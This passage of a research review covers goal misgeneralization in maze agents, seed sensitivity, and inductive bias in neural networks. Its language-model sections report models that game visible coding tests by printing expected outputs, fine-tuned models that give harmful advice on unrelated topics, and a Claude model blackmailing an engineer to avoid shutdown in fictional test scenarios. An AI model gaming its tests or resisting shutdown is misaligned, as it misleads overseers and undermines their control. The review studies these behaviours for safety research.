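When offered a red line and a green line, the new agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. This choice should indicate which channel an agent uses. It accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape.

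Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to generalize correctly because there was no choice of channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

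### One agent in 512

The largest experiment used a white line, which appears in all three channels and so gives agents more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in seed and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent, which they call Agent-439, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than moving at random when each of the two lines appeared in only one channel.

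The researchers searched 22 measurements of every agent for oddities, so they were bound to find some unusual agents. However, each measurement came from 1,000 mazes, so a preference as strong as Agent-439's cannot be an accident of the test. The rate of such agents is uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of seeing none.

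### What "goal" means for a small network

None of this requires an agent to want anything. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that task internally. They count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could also achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little further training.

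Langosco and colleagues make the idea of goal-directed behaviour more precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ through an environment. One is that an agent was trying to reach some goal, and the other is that a simple device was following fixed rules. They average the probability of the path over many possible goals to get p_agent(τ), and over many possible devices to get p_device(τ). If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is

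p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location scored over 99.9%, and paths that wandered after a change of starting point scored about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a related approach, based on how likely a policy is to do well at a particular goal by accident.

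The same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so a single training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same network.

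Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the agents that had trained with cheese near the top right corner. They also tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close by.

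Halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 internal grids of activity tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 grids with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often send the agent to a place of their choosing by changing one number out of 32,768. The network therefore represents something like a target, but it has no single fixed goal. Whether the agent heads for the cheese or the corner depends partly on the maze.

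### Predicting goals from training history

The agents discussed so far each trained on one task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents trained on up to two tasks in sequence and asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goals it will pursue.

The goal in each training maze was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, giving 108 agents. They trained 190 more with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with new colours or shapes, using 100 mazes per pair. The task was to predict from the training history alone how often an agent would reach each object first, and how often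 it would reach neither.

The main 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects, so nothing in their training rewarded consistent choices. Brown and Young checked for consistency by giving each object a score V and assuming that an agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

This formula is used to rate chess players. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used those scores to predict its choices on the rest. When near-ties were left out, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore chose fairly consistently, even in unfamiliar situations.

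Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

An agent's earlier goals also affected its later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross favoured red even more strongly, but favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training had a noticeable effect only when the two goals shared a feature.

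A simple calculation reproduces these effects of training history. Suppose an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and every colour and shape starts at 0. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they sum to 1. Training on a red diamond therefore brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already has a value of 0.5, so red and cross each need to rise by only 0.25.

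| Training goals | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the two-feature example, each stage moves the values to the nearest point that satisfies the new goal.

Brown and Young's own method, latent policy gradients, refines this calculation by accounting for two facts: some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The method has 57 adjustable numbers, which they fitted once for all 298 agents. They measured its error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies. The last column below shows how far each method closes the gap between a uniform guess and the best possible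 fit with one score per object.

| Basis of the prediction | Error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0% |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 | 59% |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 | 78% |
| All stages in order | 0.151 | 79% |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | 100% |

Knowing the earlier stage helps a lot, but knowing the order adds very little on average. The full method identified the more frequent choice in 87.7% of cases without near-ties, or 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored episodes that ended at neither object. Its 57 numbers had been fitted to these same agents' choices, but when they held back a quarter of the training histories, the error rose only to 0.153. Numbers fitted only to agents with one training stage also gave useful predictions for agents with two. Their error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for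 the uniform guess.

### How much is left for the seed?

Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so none of their comparisons isolates the effect of the seed. Their results still limit how large that effect could be, because the predictions don't use the seed and its effect must therefore fall within the prediction error. That error also includes flaws in the method and noise from testing each pair in only 100 mazes. In these mazes, what an agent trained on evidently mattered more than its seed. But an average over 276 pairs could hide a few where the seed determines which of the two an agent pursues, like the green line and the yellow gem.

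Networks trained from different seeds may also share a bias. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports on 15 image classifiers that differed in their initial random seed. All reached almost the same accuracy and developed a strong tendency to match objects by shape rather than colour, although the strength of this tendency fluctuated a lot during training. Brown and Young's agents also tended to favour shape, while Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose the yellow gem, favoured colour. The networks, images and objects all differed between these studies, so a bias that every seed shares in one setting may not carry over to another.

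## How far does the training signal fix the conduct of a language model?

The maze agents started from random weights, so everything they learned came from one or two rounds of training. A language model already has many tendencies from pretraining when its developers begin post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Post-training covers only a tiny share of the requests the model will later receive.

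How a model handles requests that its training examples don't cover may depend on what the loss or reward favours, on incidental features of the examples, on the starting model, or on the seed. These influences are hard to separate because few studies repeat the same post-training with many seeds. Most also change the data or the starting model, so what a study can show depends on what it kept the same.

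### Ten runs with the same reward

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write short programs. Each problem had several tests, but the model saw only one, and only that one counted towards its reward. The model earned 1 for passing it, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. A program could therefore earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by printing the answer that the visible test expected.

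They trained the model ten times on the same problems with the same reward, changing only the seed, and tested each resulting model on 60 new problems. They classed a run as gaming the tests if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests together, and as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. In ten further runs, they added a penalty for programs that a classifier flagged as likely cheating, based on the model's internal activity.

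| Reward | Outcome | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Gamed the tests | 7 | 90–100% | 2% |
| No penalty | Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty | Neither | 1 | 8% | 0% |
| With penalty | Gamed the tests | 2 | 68–92% | 7–35% |
| With penalty | Collapsed | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| With penalty | Neither | 7 | 42–55% | 23–45% |

Without the penalty, one run neither gamed the tests nor collapsed. It passed the visible test on only five of the 60 problems and fully solved none, so it earned about a tenth of the reward that the gaming runs did. The runs differed too much in reward to show that honest and dishonest solutions were equally good, so this does not count as underspecification. A developer who kept the highest-scoring run would always have ended up with a model that gamed the tests. The experiment does show that training was sensitive to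 the seed, as it was in the unstable fine-tunings of BERT.

The reward explains much of the agreement among the seven high-scoring runs. Even the more honest runs in the second set fully solved fewer than half of the problems, so a model that relied only on honest solutions would have earned far less than one that gamed every test. But a correct program also passes the visible test, and 1,000 characters of code lower the reward by only 0.03. A model could therefore have solved the problems within its reach, gamed the rest, and earned nearly the maximum. None of the seven did this, since each passed all the tests on just one problem in 60. This mixed strategy earns almost the same reward as gaming every problem, so something else about the training presumably favoured the latter.

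Changing the reward raised the share of runs that neither gamed the tests nor collapsed from one in ten to seven in ten, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. One of the two runs that still counted as gaming was borderline, with a gap of 33 points.

### How bad advice spreads

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad conduct from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated requests. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning a safety-trained model to write insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary messages such as "I am bored". Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

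The fine-tuning data do not determine how broadly a model applies what it learns. If the data contain only risky financial answers, a model that gives bad advice only about money fits them perfectly, and so does a model that gives bad advice about everything. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

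Misalignment spreads only partly beyond the topic a model was trained on. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models on the same 168 prompts from outside their training topics, with eight answers to each prompt. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial and 27.3% after sports.

Rates like these are hard to compare between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates depend on the questions, on the judge (usually another language model that scores the answers) and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Using eight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets, they found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in the kinds of misconduct they showed.

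Small changes to a question can also change how harmful a model's answers are. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). Depending on the tokens added, a question's average score varied by 52 to 74 points in the four models they tested. The scores varied this much with the same weights, so a test with only a few questions can easily give a misleading picture of a model.

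### Same data, different schedules

Zhang and colleagues looked for a run that had learned the bad advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps throughout the run. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly, which might move the weights into a different basin.

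They then compared every pair of runs, A and B, in which A had the lower training loss. If S is a run's average score on unrelated questions, where higher is better, the largest lead is

D = max over pairs with L_A < L_B of (S_A − S_B)

A large D would mean that one run fitted the bad advice better than another but still behaved better on other topics. The table gives D for harmlessness, on a scale of 0 to 100.

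| Number of questions | General user questions | Questions designed to test harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| All (200 and 320) | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The lead shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of it was noise. The true differences are probably smaller still, because D is based on the most extreme pair. Runs with lower loss also tended to be less harmless, with a correlation of 0.51 on the general questions and 0.75 on the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules did not produce a meaningfully different solution.

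This is evidence that the training signal fixed the average amount of misconduct quite closely, but only for one model and one data set. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which may limit how far the runs can diverge. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule but not the seed. Two runs with the same average could also misbehave on different questions.

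In another comparison, they kept the questions the same and changed the answers. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misconduct on other topics, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training itself, which can erode what a model learned in its safety training.

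### What the starting model contributes

If fine-tuning only eroded the safety training, the model should return to the way it behaved after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found some resemblance but not a simple return. For one Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code, they compared harmlessness scores at three stages:

| Question about | After pretraining | After safety training | After insecure code |
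|---|---|---|---|
| Being bored | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 68 | 99 | 94 |

The fine-tuned model was less harmless than the pretrained one on the first question, but it kept most of the benefit of safety training on the second. The correlation between the pretrained and final scores averaged about 0.3 across larger sets of questions.

The internal activity of the starting model is a better predictor. Zhang and colleagues ran each question through the model before the narrow fine-tuning and measured the activity along 150 random directions. They fitted a linear formula to these measurements to predict how harmless the answers would be after the fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. It predicts which questions will get harmful answers after a given fine-tuning, but it doesn't predict which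 of several runs will turn out better.

Li and colleagues made a similar prediction from one number, the distance between a question and the training data. If a is the starting model's representation of the question and m is its average representation of the training prompts, the distance is

distance = 1 − cos(a, m)

where the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In 12 combinations of model and data set, questions closer to the training data led to worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The same questions showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07). These figures probably overstate how well one could predict the answer to a single question, since Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

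They also tested the popular idea that such a model has adopted an evil character. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the answers were worse overall, but distance from the training data no longer predicted which answers were bad (an average correlation of −0.08 across four models). A general change of character would presumably produce a pattern more like this one, so the fine-tuned models seem to be extending what they learned to similar questions.

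None of these studies changed what the model had seen in pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) does so in a small artificial world, where every task has two versions of the right behaviour. The researchers varied how much of the second version appeared in pretraining, trained all the models on the first version, then briefly fine-tuned them on the second version of a single task. When that task was hard, the change on other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 times the change on the trained task as pretraining included more of the second version. When the task was easy, this ratio did not change. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in ordinary language.

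### Same content, different format

Li and colleagues next asked how much the form of the training data matters when the content stays the same. One of their data sets consists of odd tastes, such as a fondness for badly played recorder music. In the original, a user asks what music the assistant likes. In the altered version, the user asks for a short computer function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function gives the same answer. They similarly converted bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice.

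The versions in code format caused less misconduct on the standard questions than the versions in advice format, with an average drop of 52.5%. This fits the results on distance, because the standard questions are mostly requests for advice or opinions and so are closer to the advice format.

The format also affected what changed inside the models. Researchers can estimate a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with misconduct, then remove it. Li and colleagues did this with a model they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from it the direction found in a copy of the same starting model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

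Even the length of the training answers can affect a model's conduct. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice answering the same questions, then on bad advice again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

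Changing the format or length of the examples changes what the loss favours, so these experiments do not demonstrate underspecification in the strict sense. They do show that a description such as "trained on bad medical advice" leaves out features of the data that strongly affect the result.

### Training on actions and training on reasons

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted good conduct to spread. In tests from 2025, its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data sets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

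Their first data set closely resembled the test. It contained about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means but declined to. For the second data set, they produced new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI again declined every time, but now also discussed its values and reasons. In the third data set, users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas, and they asked for advice.

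| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and explains why | 30 million | about 3% |
| AI declines and explains why | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI took the same kind of action in the first two data sets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of the answer. The quality of the reasoning mattered in the advice data too. Claude had rewritten each of those answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, misconduct in the test scenarios was 19%.

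The models in the last two rows scored about the same, but on a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did better than the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on such scenarios did not reduce misconduct on held-out audits, and they warn that it can hide a problem by improving only the test score. Equal scores on one test and different conduct elsewhere are the outward signs of underspecification, but these two models learned from different data, so chance need not have played any part.

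Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misconduct mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the AI had no tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

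The researchers tested this explanation by changing the model that fine-tuning started from. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they kept the users' requests the same but added varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and conduct in the test scenarios improved faster during training.

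All of this comes from one company's models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in other situations.

### Rewards that depend on the starting model

The reward itself may also depend on a starting model. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers often train a reward model to imitate human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

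P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This has the same form as the chess formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. The loss depends only on differences in score between the answers in the data, so it does not determine the scores of answers very different from those. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, which may already favour some of these other answers.

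Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same human preferences, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

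Christian and colleagues found the same pattern more widely when they gave ten public reward models 27 versions of the question. Models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built from Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed, as expected, when they asked for the worst thing instead, in 27 other versions. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction training.

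The public reward models also differ in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. With 77,000 comparisons, it then stopped narrowing before it closed. In a separate series of runs with up to 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the data grew, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it.

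More data did not always remove the differences between model families. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between a Llama model and a Gemma model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its preferences too. One-word answers are a narrow test, though Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers.

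### Signal, data and starting model

The training signal most clearly affected conduct close to what it measured. Every coding run that earned a high reward did so by gaming the visible tests, and adding a penalty changed the usual outcome. In the financial experiment, the signal also largely determined the average amount of misconduct on other topics. But how far its effect extended depended on details of the data that a summary of the task would omit, such as whether bad advice came as conversation or code, and whether examples of an AI declining to cheat included a reason.

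The starting model mattered most when the training examples were few or unlike the new situation. It partly determined which questions a model answered badly after narrow fine-tuning. It also influenced reward models, though usually less as the amount of preference data increased.

The seed's effect is the least certain. Jiang and colleagues varied only the seed, but the runs that behaved differently also earned very different rewards. To find out how much of a model's conduct depends on chance in post-training, researchers would have to repeat post-training many times from one starting model, keep the runs with nearly equal reward, and compare them on a broad set of unfamiliar requests.

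## What chooses among the solutions that fit?

Many of the runs described so far shared features that the loss or reward did not require, such as the CoinRun agents' tendency to ignore the coin. These shared features must come from the inductive bias of the training procedure.

Researchers have two main explanations. One is that gradient descent has an implicit bias toward particular solutions because of how it moves through weight space. The other, the volume hypothesis, is that some functions occupy much more of weight space than others, so almost any method of searching for a fit would usually find one of the functions that occupy more.

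### The smallest solution

The first explanation is easiest to prove for linear models. In the two-feature example, gradient descent ended at the perfect fit nearest its starting point. If the weights start at zero, the nearest fit also has the smallest norm, which for two weights is √(w₁² + w₂²).

A linear model trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with label 5, can fit it with the weights (2.5, 0), (0, 5) or (2, 1), among others. These three have norms of 2.5, 5 and about 2.24. Gradient descent from zero reaches (2, 1), the fit with the smallest norm.

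The preference for small weights here was not a designer's choice. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from regularization, in which a designer accepts a slightly worse fit to get a simpler model. In their 2017 random-label study, Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common regularizers. Networks trained on the true labels still did well on held-out images, though slightly less well than with the regularizers on. Deliberate regularization therefore cannot be the main reason that networks avoid solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data.

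Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for classification in 2018. When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the line with the widest margin between it and the nearest examples. Neither proof applies directly to deep networks.

### Some functions take up more room

Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. This is true even of a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The network outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and "no" otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them always output "no" and four always output "yes". The other 11 settings each compute a different function, such as outputting "yes" only when both inputs are 1.

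Suppose the training data consist of the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with the answer "no". Fifteen settings fit these data, and 12 of them always answer "no". Picking a fitting setting at random would give this constant rule 80% of the time, although three other rules fit just as well.

The same calculation works for any network. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. This is the function's prior probability, before anyone looks at the data. If one then discards every draw that does not fit the training data, the probability that a remaining network computes f is

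P(f | data) = P(f) / Σ P(g)

where the sum runs over every function g that fits.

Suppose only two rules fit, with prior probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. The first then has a probability of 0.001/0.00101, or 99%. If training behaves like this kind of random draw, about 99 runs in 100 will follow the first rule and one will follow the second. The maze agents show a similar pattern, with one clear exception among 512, although other causes could produce it too.

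With prior probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0008, the runs would instead split about 56 to 44 between the two rules. A strong preference for one solution over another matters only while both fit the data. If one training example contradicted the first rule, the second would have a probability of 100%, however small its prior.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong version, which they think is probably false for real networks, training amounts to a random draw that depends only on the prior and the loss. In the weaker version, the volumes of the basins determine how often training ends in each, but gradient descent may still favour some points within a basin.

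Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the volume of weight space that behaves like a given trained network. For the 31-million-parameter version of Pythia, the probability that random initial weights would make almost the same predictions as the trained model is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The hypothesis concerns how this probability compares with those of other solutions, so its small size is not evidence against it. In another test, they trained one image classifier normally and a second with an added incentive to do badly on certain held-out images. Both had a low loss on the training images, but the second had a smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts. They do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

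### Guess and check

One way to test the volume hypothesis is to find weights that fit without using gradient descent. In a study that first appeared in 2022, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights, checked whether the network fitted every training example, and repeated this until they found weights that did, a method they called guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that this is equivalent to drawing once from the prior restricted to weights that fit, as the formula describes.

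Chiang and colleagues found that these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. They concluded that this performance comes mostly from the network's design, or architecture, and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight from the range −1 to 1, which is large for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and gradient descent almost stops.

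Peleg and Hein compared gradient descent with guess and check on telling a handwritten 0 from a 7, using 16 training images and 2,000 networks for each method. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, gradient descent rose to 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which class these networks choose.

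Networks found by guess and check already classified all 16 images correctly, but training them further with gradient descent improved almost all of them on new images.

Both explanations get some support. Random answers would score 50%. A typical network that fits 16 images scores 33 points higher, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points.

Gradient descent did better in wider networks, while width made little difference to guess and check. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guess and check, but that result reversed when Peleg and Hein changed how the loss was adjusted for the size of the weights. Extra layers made guess and check worse and left gradient descent the same or worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

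The training sets had at most 32 images because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. With two possible labels per image, random answers would match all the labels for 16 images about once in 65,000 attempts, and for 32 images about once in 4.3 billion.

### Width and depth in a simpler model

Alexander and colleagues studied width and depth mathematically in a model that has to complete a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. In the simplest case, every row of the true table is a multiple of the same row. If the top row is 2 and 4 and the bottom row begins with 3, the missing number must be 6, but without that pattern it could be anything.

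The model represents the table as a product of weight matrices, one for each layer. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the true table in some two-layer cases. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider. In the limit, it does no better on the unmeasured part of the table than random weights chosen without using the data. This happens because the entries in a very wide random network's table are almost independent, so matching the measurements gives no information about the rest.

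Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is nearly always close to a table with the multiplication pattern, so deep random networks that match the measurements usually get the rest of the table right too. The probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Deep networks succeed here because the true table happens to have the same pattern.

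The depth theorem applies only to linear networks with rescaled weights and to true tables with this exact pattern. Peleg and Hein's image classifiers met none of these conditions, so the theorem does not contradict their results, although it seems to. The width theorem covers some nonlinear networks, but not those with ReLU units, which Peleg and Hein used. In both studies, extra width helped gradient descent more than it helped guess and check, or at least did not harm gradient descent in the same way.

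### Up to 600 images

Another study from 2026 supports the volume hypothesis. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang used a technique from physics to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level of performance. In many of their models, the most common kind of low-loss solution did at least as well on new data as solutions found by carefully tuned gradient descent.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that this study used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein had, so they tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

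Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, which made it possible to count the settings of the weights. But the networks had at least 76,000 weights, too many to check every setting. The researchers instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time and records each network's training and test accuracy. The more often a combination of accuracies has come up, the less likely the algorithm is to accept a move to it. After hundreds of millions of steps, it visits all the combinations in the chosen range about equally often. The researchers can then calculate how many settings have each combination from how much the algorithm had to lower the chance of accepting moves to it.

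The researchers could then find the most common test accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly. Guess and check would achieve roughly this accuracy. The table shows their basic network's percentage accuracy on handwritten digits. The last column averages the gap over three network designs and two image collections.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap | Average gap |
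|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 10.7 |

Pakman and colleagues tested gradient descent both with all the images at every step, as in the table, and with small batches. The gap shrank in all 12 comparisons when the number of images rose from 30 to 300. When it rose from 300 to 600, the gap shrank in eight comparisons and grew in four. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data increase.

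However, any gap in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100%, and the ratio of their error rates did not shrink consistently. For the basic network on handwritten digits, with 30 training images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Two-valued weights are also unusual, and 600 images is a small training set. The method would be hard to extend, since the longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

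These image experiments all tested the networks on images from the same source as the training data, so they do not show whether networks found by random sampling would behave like trained ones out of distribution.

### Simplicity bias

In the network with 27 settings, the most common function was also one of the simplest, giving the same answer for every input. Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that larger networks follow a similar pattern. According to Pakman and colleagues, the probability that random weights compute a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, seven extra bits would make a function about 100 times less likely, the same ratio as in the two-rule calculation above.

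Networks tend to learn simple functions. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of it. Simple functions take up more of weight space, and they do well on new data if the true rule is also simple.

The simplest rule is not always the intended one, though, and the preferred rule can change as the data grow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a training set when they already have the inputs. One can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information they need to correct its mistakes. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message in bits is

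length of rule + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of examples. The extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule would.

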